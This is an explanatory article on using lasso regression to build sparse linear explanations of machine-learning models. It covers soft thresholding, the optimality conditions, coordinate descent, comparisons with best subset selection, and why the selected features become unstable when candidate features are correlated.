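# Sparse linear regression for explaining models: the lasso and the problem of correlated features

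## What is a sparse linear explanation?

A sparse linear explanation is a short list of features, each with a weight, whose weighted sum approximates a quantity people want to understand. Researchers use such lists to describe how machine-learning models behave. They often find the lists with the lasso, a form of linear regression that gives most features a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose a company uses a neural network to give each customer email an urgency score. The network has millions of internal weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why an email got its score. An auditor has the scores for 5,000 emails and has measured 300 things about each email, such as its length in words and in characters, the number of exclamation marks, whether "refund" or "money back" appears, and the hour it was sent. The auditor's manager asks for the five measurements that explain the scores. The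 300 measurements are the candidate features, and the score is the target. Many of the candidates overlap, and this causes much of what can go wrong with the list of five. For example, an email with many words also has many characters, and people who write "refund" often write "money back" too.

### Coefficients, correlation and redundancy

Linear regression predicts the target as a weighted sum of the candidates:

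ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the values of the p candidates for one email, ŷ is the predicted score, β₀ is a constant, and the other βs are the coefficients. Ordinary least squares, the standard version, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. If β₁ is 4 and two emails have the same values for every candidate except x₁, the email whose x₁ is one unit higher gets a predicted score 4 points higher.

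A one-unit change is hard to compare across candidates when one counts characters and another is an hour of the day. Analysts usually standardise the candidates first by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one unit is always one standard deviation. This is especially important for the lasso because it penalises large coefficients. *A Survey of L1 Regression* (Vidaurre, Bielza and Larrañaga, 2013) explains that standardising keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of measurement. Without it, switching a candidate from metres to kilometres could change which candidates the lasso selects.

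Correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1 (a perfect line, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (no linear trend) to 1 (a perfect line, with both rising together). For standardised features, it is the average of their product over the data.

Ordinary least squares, run on the auditor's 300 candidates, will almost always return 300 non-zero coefficients. The features with non-zero coefficients form the selected set, which here is too large to meet a request for five. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) criticized such fits for two reasons. Their coefficients vary a lot from sample to sample, so shrinking some of them, or setting them to zero, can improve prediction. Also, an analyst with many predictors would often like to see the smaller group with the strongest effects.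 Tibshirani's example used eight clinical measurements on men about to have prostate surgery to predict the log blood level of prostate specific antigen. The lasso kept three: cancer volume, prostate weight, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles.

A useful short list also has to avoid redundancy. A feature is redundant if it adds little to the prediction once the other selected features are known, which is different from being irrelevant. Suppose the urgency score depends on word count plus unrelated noise, word count explains 60 per cent of the variance in the scores, and word count and character count have a correlation of 0.95. Character count on its own then explains 0.95² × 60, or about 54 per cent, but it adds nothing beyond chance to a regression that already includes word count. A five-feature list that includes both therefore wastes a place. Redundancy also depends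 on which features are already on the list. If character count is selected first, word count adds only about 6 percentage points.

The direct way to find the best five features is to try every set of five, but 300 candidates give about 19.6 billion such sets. Choosing a subset also means either keeping or dropping each feature entirely, and Tibshirani noted that small changes in the data can produce very different models. The lasso replaces the search with a single optimisation, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

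That penalty is older than its use in statistics. Denoyelle, Duval and Peyré (2015), in *Support Recovery for Sparse Deconvolution of Positive Measures*, trace it to seismic prospecting, where geophysicists could treat the changes in density underground as a few sharp spikes. Santosa and Symes proposed minimising the sum of absolute values in the mid-1980s to reconstruct trains of spikes from incomplete data, according to *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*. Tibshirani brought the idea to regression and named it the lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". He was motivated by the statistician Leo Breiman's "non-negative garotte", which takes the ordinary least-squares coefficients and shrinks each by its own factor. Tibshirani worried that those starting coefficients behave badly when the candidates are highly correlated.

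The geophysicists assumed sparsity because they believed it described the rock. The auditor, at first, seeks a sparse explanation only because the manager wants one, and the classifier may or may not actually depend on just a few things.

### Label, output or activation

The same regression code can fit any column of numbers, and what a good fit is evidence for depends on which column the analyst chose to predict.

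The target may be a label in the data. Instead of the classifier's scores, the auditor could use the regression to predict whether the staff who handled each email later marked it as urgent. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study, in which researchers looked for concepts in news headlines that predicted how much engagement each headline got. A good fit supports a claim about headlines and readers, such as that headlines with a given property tend to get more clicks. The list doesn't describe a neural network's behaviour, even if a network supplied the features.

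The target may instead be a model's output, as in the auditor's original task. In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used the lasso to estimate which sentences of a supplied document had led a language model to its answer. They deleted random subsets of the sentences and measured each time how probable the original answer still was. They then ran a lasso with the sentences (1 for present, 0 for deleted) as candidates and a rescaled version of that probability as the target. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the document had 98 sentences and the method needed only 32 such deletions. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution with 98 unknown coefficients and 32 observations, but the lasso worked because few sentences mattered. The researchers found the same in many of the other answers they checked, which is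 some evidence for assuming sparsity here.

The fitted formula in that study is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either in general or near one input. LIME, a widely used explanation method, fits a sparse linear surrogate around a single input. A good fit supports a claim about how the language model responds to those sentences, but doesn't show that the answer is true. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a sentence the model misread can lead to a false answer, and that sentence should then get a high score.

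The third possibility is an internal activation, one of the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the lasso to regress features from a later point in a language model on features from an earlier point. Non-zero coefficients become the links in a map of the network. A good fit supports the claim that the earlier features together predict the later one. The researchers call the regression a surrogate for the network's nonlinear computation, and they aim to recover a skeleton of which components depend on which, not the causal effect of each link. This caution is warranted because they only observe activations without changing them, and an earlier feature can predict a later one when both depend on something the regression left out.

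Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that applied LIME or SHAP (a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature) to a trained model. In 42.5 per cent of them, the researchers treated an explanation of the model's predictions as evidence about the real outcome. For example, they took a feature that raised the predicted risk of losing a customer to be a reason why customers leave. In leading journals, the rate was 16.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew the true relationships. Explanations of highly accurate models could still get those relationships wrong, and of the data properties they varied, correlation between features reduced the explanations' accuracy the most.

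The right target depends on who needs the explanation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast an applicant whom a bank's algorithm has refused a loan with a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. The applicant needs to know what the bank's model uses, even if the model is a bad one. The biologist wants to find the genes and cares little about any particular model. To test the biologist's case, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a lasso. A ranking that credited only the genes in the lasso's formula described the model correctly, but it found fewer of the 40 genes than a ranking that shared credit with correlated genes.

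### What can serve as a candidate

The simplest candidate features are the model's own input variables, such as an applicant's age and income. With text, the usual choice is the presence or absence of words, sentences or longer passages. These are practical because an analyst can delete a sentence and run the model again, which is harder to do with a feature such as tone.

Tone is an example of a human-named concept. Someone lists the concepts in advance, such as "angry" or "mentions a deadline", and people or a language model then label each input for them. Concept bottleneck models are networks that have such a list built in and make their predictions from the concepts on it. These concepts are easy to understand, but the regression can only select ones that someone thought to list.

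Sparse autoencoders are a way around that limit. Inside a language model, a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer vector whose entries are almost all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original from the few that remain. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and enforces sparsity, either by penalizing the absolute values of the entries for each input, as the lasso does with coefficients, or by keeping only the largest few entries. This assumes that any one sentence contains only a few of the many concepts found in a large collection of text. Each position in the long vector is called a latent, and many latents respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations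 in scientific papers, two early examples. The latents have to be described separately. Typically a language model compares texts that activate a latent strongly with texts that don't, then proposes a description, which may be wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that someone can describe. A regression selects features, which must then be described before the result can be called a list of concepts.

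### Stability, accuracy and faithfulness

Predictive accuracy is how closely the weighted sum matches the target on data not used in the fitting. For the auditor, the target is the classifier's output, so an accurate explanation reproduces the classifier's email scores even if they are bad.

Stability is how much the selected set of features stays the same when the data, the random sampling or the settings change slightly. (Some writers on explanation use the word to mean that similar inputs should get similar explanations.) In Tibshirani's prostate example, the lasso selected three features. When it was refitted to 200 resampled versions of the data, the middle 90 per cent of each coefficient's values excluded zero for two of them but not for prostate weight, so the selection of prostate weight was less secure.

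Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, rather than what merely correlates with its output. The natural test is to change or remove a feature and see how the output changes. For example, if a sentence led the model to an answer, deleting that sentence should make the answer noticeably less likely.

A list can have any of these properties without the others. The auditor might get word count from one month's emails and character count from the next, with almost identical predictions, so the lists would be accurate but unstable. Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a large enough penalty on the coefficients leaves the list empty for every sample. A faithful list can also be inaccurate. If the classifier adds up small contributions from 200 features, a list of any five of them contains only features it uses, but those five may account for very little of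 the score.

A list that is accurate and stable but unfaithful is harder to notice. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. One standard way of dividing up the credit for the model's predictions still gave body mass index a share, because it is correlated with features that the model does use. If an analyst's candidate features included body mass index but not waist circumference, a lasso could well select body mass index in sample after sample and predict the model's output accurately. Yet changing only a patient's body mass index would not change that output. Body mass index would be a proxy, a feature that predicts the target only through its correlation with something else that matters.

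An unstable list can reflect a change in the model rather than a fault in the explanation. Many models can be about equally accurate on the same data while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. If the company retrains its classifier and the auditor's list changes, the new classifier may rely on different features, and each list could be faithful to the version it explains.

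Faithfulness is also harder to test when there is more than one correct explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that for some models and inputs, several feature-based explanations are equally correct. Suppose a classifier marks an email as urgent if it contains "refund" or "chargeback", and an email contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the classification, so by that test neither word mattered. But the classification does change if both are deleted, so together they were decisive. Before testing whether a list of features is faithful, the auditor has to decide which of these facts the list should include.

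## How does the lasso choose its features?

Given n observations, the lasso finds the coefficients that minimise

(1/2n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here y is the column of target values, X is a table with a row for each observation and a column for each candidate feature, and β is the list of coefficients. The first term is half the average squared prediction error. The second is the penalty strength λ times ‖β‖₁, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, |β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares, and a high enough λ makes every coefficient zero.

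Suppose the analyst has standardised the target as well as the candidates. The constant β₀ is then zero, which keeps the algebra short.

Values of λ from different sources are often not comparable. glmnet, a widely used lasso package for the statistical language R, averages the squared errors over the observations, as above. *Data-driven configuration tuning of glmnet for balancing accuracy and computational efficiency* (2026) gives glmnet's formulas. But Tibshirani, Bien and colleagues (2010), in *Strong Rules for Discarding Predictors in Lasso-type Problems*, use the sum of squared errors. With 5,000 emails, a λ of 0.2 with the average gives the same fit as a λ of 1,000 with the sum.

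### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

Start with a single candidate x that has correlation c with the target. The averages of x² and y² are both 1, and the average of xy is c, so half the average squared error works out as ½ − cβ + ½β². Leaving out the constant, the lasso minimises

½β² − cβ + λ|β|

Say c is positive. A negative β would only make things worse, so β is zero or positive, and for positive β the slope of this expression is β − c + λ. If c is greater than λ, the slope reaches zero at β = c − λ, and that is the minimum. If c is λ or less, the slope is positive all the way, so the lowest point is at β = 0. A negative c gives the mirror image. In one formula,

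β = sign(c) × max(|c| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. With λ = 0.2, a correlation of 0.3 gives a coefficient of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.15 gives zero.

Ridge regression, an older method, penalizes the squares of the coefficients. If the penalty is ½λβ² instead of λ|β|, the slope of the objective is β − c + λβ, which is zero at β = c/(1 + λ). This coefficient is exactly zero only when c is zero. With λ = 0.2, a correlation of c = 0.15 gives a ridge coefficient of 0.125, so ridge keeps the feature.

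The two penalties differ in how they treat small coefficients. Suppose we raise the coefficient of the candidate with a correlation of 0.15 from 0 to 0.01. The error term improves by about 0.0015, but the lasso penalty rises by 0.002, which outweighs the improvement. A smaller increase wouldn't help either, because the improvement and the penalty shrink together. The ridge penalty rises by only 0.00001. Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008) explain in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* that the squared penalty pushes a coefficient towards zero in proportion to its size, so the push fades as the coefficient gets small, while the absolute-value penalty pushes equally hard on every non-zero coefficient.

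When the candidates are uncorrelated with each other, the squared error splits into a separate term for each one. As Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007) point out in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*, the lasso then soft-thresholds each candidate's correlation with the target separately. It selects the candidates whose correlation exceeds λ in absolute value, so they can be found by sorting the correlations.

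### Correlated candidates and the residual

Once candidates are correlated, what matters is how each one relates to the residual, the part of the target that the current weighted sum fails to predict. Call the average product of a candidate and the residual its residual correlation. (Strictly this is a covariance, because nobody rescales the residual to have a standard deviation of one.)

Nudging a candidate's coefficient away from zero by a tiny amount ε reduces the error term by ε times the absolute residual correlation, provided the nudge is in the right direction, and adds ελ to the penalty. At the minimum no nudge can help, which gives two conditions:

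- If a feature is in the selected set, its residual correlation is exactly λ in absolute value and has the same sign as its coefficient.
- If a feature is out, its residual correlation is at most λ in absolute value.

These are the lasso's optimality conditions, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The objective is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global one, so any set of coefficients that meets the conditions for every candidate is a solution. This makes answers easy to check. Tibshirani, Bien and colleagues use this check to save time. They first apply a quick rule to discard candidates that will probably have zero coefficients. The software then solves the smaller problem, tests the discarded candidates against the second condition, and brings back any that fail.

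Suppose the auditor has three candidates: x₁ is whether an email contains "refund", x₂ is the number of exclamation marks, and x₃ is whether the email contains "money back". Their correlations with the urgency score are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. The two phrases have a correlation of 0.75 with each other, and exclamation marks are uncorrelated with both. With λ = 0.2, the lasso's coefficients are 0.6 for x₁, 0.1 for x₂ and zero for x₃. The residual correlations confirm it:

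- x₁: 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, equal to λ, so it is in.
- x₂: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, equal to λ, so it is in.
- x₃: 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.15, below λ, so it is out.

Choosing the two features most correlated with the score would have given x₁ and x₃. But x₃'s correlation with the score, 0.6, is exactly what we would expect if "money back" were related to urgency only through its overlap with "refund". It equals the correlation between x₃ and x₁ (0.75) times the correlation between x₁ and the score (0.8). An ordinary regression on x₁ and x₃ therefore explains 64 per cent of the variance in the scores, the same as x₁ alone, while a regression on x₁ and x₂ explains 73 per cent.

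### The path as the penalty falls

The selected set depends on λ, so analysts usually look at the solutions for a range of λ values, called the lasso path. The path starts at the smallest λ for which every coefficient is zero. This λ equals the largest absolute correlation between any candidate and the target, which is 0.8 in the example.

Once λ falls below 0.8, x₁ enters with a coefficient of 0.8 − λ. Once λ falls below 0.3, x₂ also enters, with a coefficient of 0.3 − λ. The residual correlation of x₃ is 0.6 − 0.75 × (0.8 − λ), or 0.75λ. This is below λ throughout the path, so x₃ never enters. In a real sample the numbers would not cancel exactly, and x₃ would probably enter near the end of the path with a tiny coefficient.

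*Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) showed how to compute the entire path by jumping from one such event to the next. The algorithm starts with all coefficients at zero and finds the candidate most correlated with the target. It raises that candidate's coefficient until a second candidate is equally correlated with the residual. It then changes both coefficients together, in the one combination that keeps their correlations with the residual equal as those correlations decline, until a third candidate is equally correlated, and so on. The name refers to the direction in which the fit moves, which makes the same angle with each selected feature. Between events every coefficient changes along a straight line, so a few corner points describe the whole path.

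To turn this procedure into the lasso, the algorithm must drop a selected feature when its coefficient reaches zero, then recalculate the direction. Otherwise the coefficient would take the opposite sign to the residual correlation and break the first optimality condition. A feature can therefore enter the list, leave as λ falls further, and return. Efron and colleagues ran the method on data from 442 diabetes patients, using ten baseline measurements to predict the progress of the disease a year later. Body mass index entered first, followed by a blood serum measurement called S5, blood pressure, and a second serum measurement. Only one feature left the list, and it returned a step later. When they added squares and products of the measurements, making 64 candidates, features left often, and the path took 103 steps instead of the 64 it would have taken if none had left.

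### One coefficient at a time

Much lasso software, glmnet included, uses a simpler algorithm called coordinate descent. It updates one coefficient at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. Start with any coefficients, such as all zeros.
2. For candidate j, subtract from the target everything that the other candidates currently predict. What is left is the partial residual.
3. Take the average product of candidate j and the partial residual, soft-threshold it at λ, and make the result the new coefficient.
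4. Move on to the next candidate, and keep cycling through them all until the coefficients stop changing.

Each update is the single-candidate problem again, with the partial residual in place of the target. In the auditor's example, starting from zeros and taking the candidates in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives the answer in a single pass. A less lucky order, with x₃ first, takes four:

| Pass | x₃ | x₁ | x₂ |
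|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.469 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.564 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 |

On the first pass, x₃ gets a large coefficient because nothing else is in the model yet. As x₁ accounts for more of the prediction, less is left for x₃ to explain. On the fourth pass, the average product of x₃ and the partial residual is 0.177, which is below the threshold.

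The order of the updates doesn't affect the final answer here. Friedman and colleagues explain that coordinate descent reliably reaches the minimum because the error term is smooth and convex, and the penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each coefficient. Their counterexample is a relative of the lasso that also penalises differences between neighbouring coefficients, so its penalty can't be split up by coefficient. In one problem with 100 coefficients, two neighbours should both have been about −1.05, but the algorithm got stuck at −0.69 because improving the fit required changing both at once.

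The software computes a path by solving for a high λ first, then using each solution as the starting point for the next, slightly lower value. This is fast because few coefficients change between neighbouring values. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) reports that glmnet took under 0.01 seconds on an ordinary laptop to solve for 100 values of λ with 500 observations and 100 candidate features.

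### Shrinkage and refitting

The penalty that removes x₃ also reduces the coefficients of the features that stay. An ordinary regression on x₁ and x₂ gives coefficients of 0.8 and 0.3. The lasso gives 0.6 and 0.1, each lower by exactly λ, so x₁ loses a quarter of its coefficient and x₂ loses two thirds. Someone who read the lasso's coefficients as measures of importance would conclude that "refund" matters six times as much as exclamation marks, when the ratio without the penalty is under three. The lasso's predictions also explain less of the variance, 65 per cent instead of 73.

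When selected features are correlated, the amount by which the lasso shrinks each coefficient depends on the correlations and the coefficients' signs as well as on λ. Suppose two selected features have a correlation of 0.75 and λ = 0.2. If their coefficients have the same sign, each shrinks by 0.2/1.75, or about 0.11. If the signs are opposite, each shrinks by 0.2/0.25, or 0.8.

A common remedy is to use the lasso only to pick the features and then run ordinary least squares on them. Efron and colleagues suggested this hybrid, but warned that although it always improves the fit to the data at hand, it doesn't necessarily improve the true accuracy. In the diabetes data, refitting with four or more features raised the share of variance explained by only around 0.01, from about 0.50.

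Some shrinkage can be worth keeping. If the data are noisy, unpenalised coefficients partly reflect the noise, and pulling them towards zero makes predictions on new data better. The relaxed lasso leaves the amount to be tuned. In the simplified version that Hastie and colleagues tested, the final coefficients are

γ × (lasso coefficients) + (1 − γ) × (refitted coefficients)

with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, the auditor's coefficients would be 0.7 and 0.2. The selected set is the same for every γ, so refitting cannot repair a bad selection.

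### Setting the penalty strength

Analysts usually set λ by cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they split the data into ten parts, fit the lasso at each candidate λ on nine of them, and measure the prediction error on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then average the errors for each λ and choose the λ with the lowest average.

Choosing λ by cross-validation is a sensible way to get good predictions, but it often selects more features than an explanation needs. One cause is shrinkage. A λ high enough to keep out useless features also makes the coefficients of useful ones much too small, so the predictions are poor. A lower λ reduces the shrinkage but lets other features in. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, the lasso tuned for prediction consistently kept more features than its competitors, while the relaxed lasso, which can undo the shrinkage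 separately, mostly did not. The extra features are often false discoveries. In the simulations in *What is in the model?* (Xu, Ferreira and Tegge, 2025), the false discovery rate under cross-validation never fell below about 30 per cent, however large the sample.

The auditor's manager asked for five features, so the auditor could instead search for a λ that leaves exactly five coefficients non-zero. Software can do this by repeatedly halving a range of λ values, lowering λ when the list is too short and raising it when the list is too long. Efron and colleagues note that with quantitative data, features normally enter and leave the path one at a time, so every list length up to the longest occurs somewhere on the path. Because features can leave, two separate ranges of λ may both give five features, possibly different ones. When there are fewer observations than candidate features, the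 lasso generally selects no more features than there are observations. In the Antarctica example, with 32 deletions, at most 32 of the 98 sentences could have had a non-zero coefficient.

Fixing the number of features, k, determines which features are selected but not their weights. In the three-candidate example, any λ from 0.3 up to 0.8 selects x₁ alone, but its coefficient shrinks from 0.5 to almost zero as λ increases. Refitting gives 0.8 for every λ in that range, so it makes more sense to report refitted coefficients when k is fixed in advance. Fixing k also makes lists from different samples or models easier to compare, because they are all the same length. It doesn't show whether five is a reasonable number, and the auditor can learn how much those five features miss only by measuring the prediction error on new emails.

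Hanke, Dijkstra and colleagues (2023), in *Variable selection in linear regression models*, tested how much the choice of k matters by running the lasso and three other methods at every k from 1 to 15, on data with ten relevant features. Performance changed gradually with k, so being off by a feature or two did little harm. The ranking of the methods was much the same as when each had its ideal setting.

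### Best subset, forward selection and matching pursuit

Best subset selection is a more direct way than the lasso to find the best k features, such as the best five. It minimises ‖y − Xβ‖² with at most k non-zero coefficients. It does not penalise the size of the coefficients, so it does not shrink them. For decades, statisticians considered it computationally infeasible with more than about 30 candidate features.

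Forward selection is the fast approximation. It picks the single feature that fits best, then the one that most improves the fit alongside the first, and continues until it has k. In the three-candidate example it chooses x₁ and then x₂, as the lasso does. But it never removes a feature it has chosen. Suppose urgency depends on whether an email mentions a deadline and whether it mentions a refund, which are uncorrelated with each other and each have a correlation of 0.6 with the score. Emails that mention either tend to be longer, so word count has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them and 0.72 with the score. With k = 2, forward selection picks word count first and can then add only one of the two real causes, and this pair explains 56 per cent of the variance. The best pair, deadline and refund, explains 72 per cent. The lasso also begins with word count, but as λ falls, the word-count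 coefficient peaks at 0.3 and then declines while the other two coefficients grow, reaching zero only at λ = 0.

Matching pursuit, which comes from signal processing, is greedy in the same way. At each step it finds the candidate most correlated with the residual and adjusts only that candidate's coefficient, so it may return to the same feature several times. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the selected coefficients after each addition, so it differs from forward selection only in how it compares candidates. Forward selection first removes the part of each candidate that the selected features already predict, then rescales the rest. Orthogonal matching pursuit skips the rescaling, so it is less likely than forward selection to add a candidate that the selected features largely predict.

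In 2016, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder showed that modern optimisation software could solve best subset problems with hundreds or thousands of candidates. In their simulations, best subset selection consistently predicted better than the lasso or forward selection. Hastie and colleagues repeated and extended those simulations with four problem sizes, from 100 observations of 10 candidates to 100 observations of 1,000, with five or ten strong features in each. They set the correlation between neighbouring candidates to 0, 0.35 or 0.7, and varied the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the predictable part of the target divided by the variance of the rest) from 0.05 to 6. They tuned every method by its prediction error on a separate validation set.

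The lasso predicted better than best subset when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, and worse when it was high. With neighbouring candidates correlated at 0.35 and the strong features side by side, best subset overtook the lasso at a ratio of about 1.2 for 10 candidates and 0.4 for 100. With 1,000 candidates it often never did. Forward selection did about as well as best subset throughout, and the researchers attributed its poor results in the 2016 study to how that study had chosen k. The relaxed lasso did best overall, although the journal version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (2020), ranks it slightly behind best subset when the signal is strong. In the three larger problems, best subset took about two hours to compute a path, even with a limit of three minutes per subset size, while the lasso took under 0.02 seconds. The software often ran out of time before proving that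 its answer was the best, which may have hurt best subset in the largest problems.

An exact search through billions of subsets can do worse than an approximation because looking for the best fit also favours subsets that fit the noise. In an example from Hesterberg and colleagues, the best of ten useless candidates has a 40 per cent chance of passing a significance test at the 5 per cent level. The lasso's shrinkage offsets this effect. It also makes the lasso's predictions change smoothly when the target values change slightly, whereas the predictions of best subset and forward selection jump whenever one feature replaces another.

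Hastie and colleagues thought signal-to-noise ratios above 1 were rare in noisy observational data, since a perfect model would then have to explain more than half the variance. Such ratios may not be rare when the goal is to explain a model's output. The email classifier always gives the same email the same score, so the only noise is the part of the score that a weighted sum of the 300 candidates can't express. If the candidates capture most of the score, the auditor's ratio is in the range where best subset and the relaxed lasso did well.

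These results are about prediction, and two lists of features can predict equally well even if only one contains the right ones. Hanke and colleagues therefore counted how many of the ten relevant features each method found and how many irrelevant ones it included. They ran 270 simulated scenarios and six more using real correlations between genes in ovarian tumours, and used the best possible setting for each method. Best subset reliably won only when the signal was strong and the candidates were nearly uncorrelated. It found at most five or six of the relevant features in one case with 1,000 observations, 100 candidates, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.42 and a correlation of 0.7 between the relevant features. More computing time would not have helped, because this also happened in runs where the software had proved its answer optimal.

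Best subset probably went wrong because six such features together account for about 97 per cent of the variance in the sum of all ten. A seventh would explain only about another 0.3 per cent of the variance in the target, and the luckiest of the 90 irrelevant candidates can easily beat that by chance. Best subset did find the ten best-fitting features, as designed, but some of them were irrelevant.

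Other comparisons have favoured best subset selection more. *Best-Subset Selection in Generalized Linear Models* (2023) introduces a fast best subset algorithm that recovered the true set of features in simulated data with yes-or-no outcomes, even when the candidates were correlated, while the lasso kept adding false features. The algorithm's designers ran this test themselves. Xu and colleagues also favoured searching over subsets, and scored each subset by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of log n for every feature included. With six candidates, three of them relevant, checking every subset found exactly the right three almost every time once the sample was large enough, as did using BIC to choose λ on the lasso path. Stepwise selection levelled off at about 90 per cent. With 50 candidates, a randomised search over subsets still succeeded, but the lasso path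 with BIC did much worse when the candidates were highly correlated, even in large samples.

The studies disagree partly because they used different amounts of data. Xu and colleagues used up to 6,400 observations, and with 50 candidate features their best methods needed about 3,200 to select features almost perfectly, even with strong effects and no correlation. Hanke and colleagues used at most 1,000. They also gave the lasso the λ that best separated relevant from irrelevant features, which no analyst could know in practice.

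## What happens when two candidates are nearly interchangeable?

Suppose the auditor's table contains word count twice, under two column names, and word count has a correlation of 0.8 with the urgency score. With one copy and λ = 0.3, the lasso coefficient is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With two copies, coefficients of 0.5 and 0 give exactly the same predictions as 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 and 0.25. The penalty is also the same, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, because the absolute values add up to 0.5 each time. Every way of splitting the 0.5 is therefore a lasso solution, as long as neither part is negative. (Coefficients of 0.6 and −0.1 give the same predictions too, but their penalty is 0.21.)

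Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that when two candidates are identical, the lasso can split their combined coefficient between them in any proportion without changing the fit or the penalty. Ridge regression always gives identical candidates equal coefficients because it penalizes the squares of the coefficients, so 0.25 and 0.25 has half the penalty of 0.5 and 0. The elastic net combines the two penalties partly for this reason.

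With the lasso, the solution the auditor sees depends on the software. Coordinate descent, starting from zeros, gives the entire coefficient of 0.5 to whichever copy it updates first. The second copy's average product with the partial residual is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so soft thresholding at 0.3 sets its coefficient to zero. If the auditor swapped the two columns, the lasso would select the other copy.

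### When the solution is unique

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) shows that for a given dataset and λ, the lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. If there are infinitely many, they all make the same predictions on that dataset and have the same sum of absolute coefficients, and no feature has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative one in another. But the solutions can select different features.

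His example has five observations and ten candidate features. The target is −x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and x₄ is the average of x₂ and x₃. At λ = 1, one algorithm selected x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and another selected only the first three. He then used linear programming to find the range of each coefficient across all the solutions. The coefficient of x₂ ranges from 0.25 to 0.87, so every solution includes x₂. The coefficient of x₃ ranges from 0 to 0.62 and that of x₄ from 0 to 1.25, so some solutions omit x₃ and others omit x₄, though none omits both. A solution can therefore leave out x₃, which is part of the formula for the target, and include x₄, which isn't.

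The solution is unique if the columns of X are in general position, meaning that no column equals a weighted sum of up to n others with weights that add up to 1, even after flipping the signs of any columns. A duplicate breaks this condition with a single weight of 1, and x₄ breaks it with two weights of ½. The weights must add up to 1 because only then can one column replace the others without changing the total penalty.

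If the candidates come from a continuous distribution, their columns are in general position with probability one, however many candidates and observations there are. *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2018) extends this result to penalties on combinations of coefficients, with one further condition when candidates outnumber observations. Ties are mainly a risk with discrete features, and many of the auditor's candidates are discrete. In a small batch of emails, "refund" and "money back" might appear in exactly the same messages, making their columns identical.

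### A small lead is enough

A unique solution can still change completely from one sample to the next. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a positive correlation ρ with each other and positive correlations c₁ and c₂ with the target, where c₁ is larger than both c₂ and λ. If the lasso selects only x₁, its coefficient is c₁ − λ, and the residual correlation of x₂ is c₂ − ρ(c₁ − λ). By the second optimality condition, x₂ stays out if this is at most λ, which rearranges to

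c₁ − c₂ ≥ (1 − ρ)(c₁ − λ)

(The residual correlation must also be at least −λ. This only fails for very small λ, below about 0.005 in the first row of the table below.)

The left side is the lead that x₁ has over x₂. The right side is the lead it needs, which shrinks towards zero as the two candidates become more alike. When the lead is too small, the lasso selects both, and their coefficients differ by (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.95, that is 20 times the lead. At λ = 0.3, five possible samples give these results:

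| c₁ | c₂ | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.344 | 0.144 |
| 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.144 | 0.344 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.500 |

In the first row, x₁ leads by 0.05, and the required lead is only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. In the last row, the positions are reversed, and the list contains only x₂.

Sampling noise can produce any of these rows. Suppose both true correlations are 0.775 and the auditor has only 100 emails. For normally distributed data with variances known to be 1, the difference between the two average products has a standard error of √(2(1 − ρ)/n), or about 0.03. Standardising within each sample reduces it to about 0.02. Around the middle of the table, a lead of about 0.024 is enough to exclude the other feature, so the lasso will select just one of the two in roughly one sample in five,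 with each equally likely to be selected. A lead as large as 0.05 occurs in only about one sample in a hundred.

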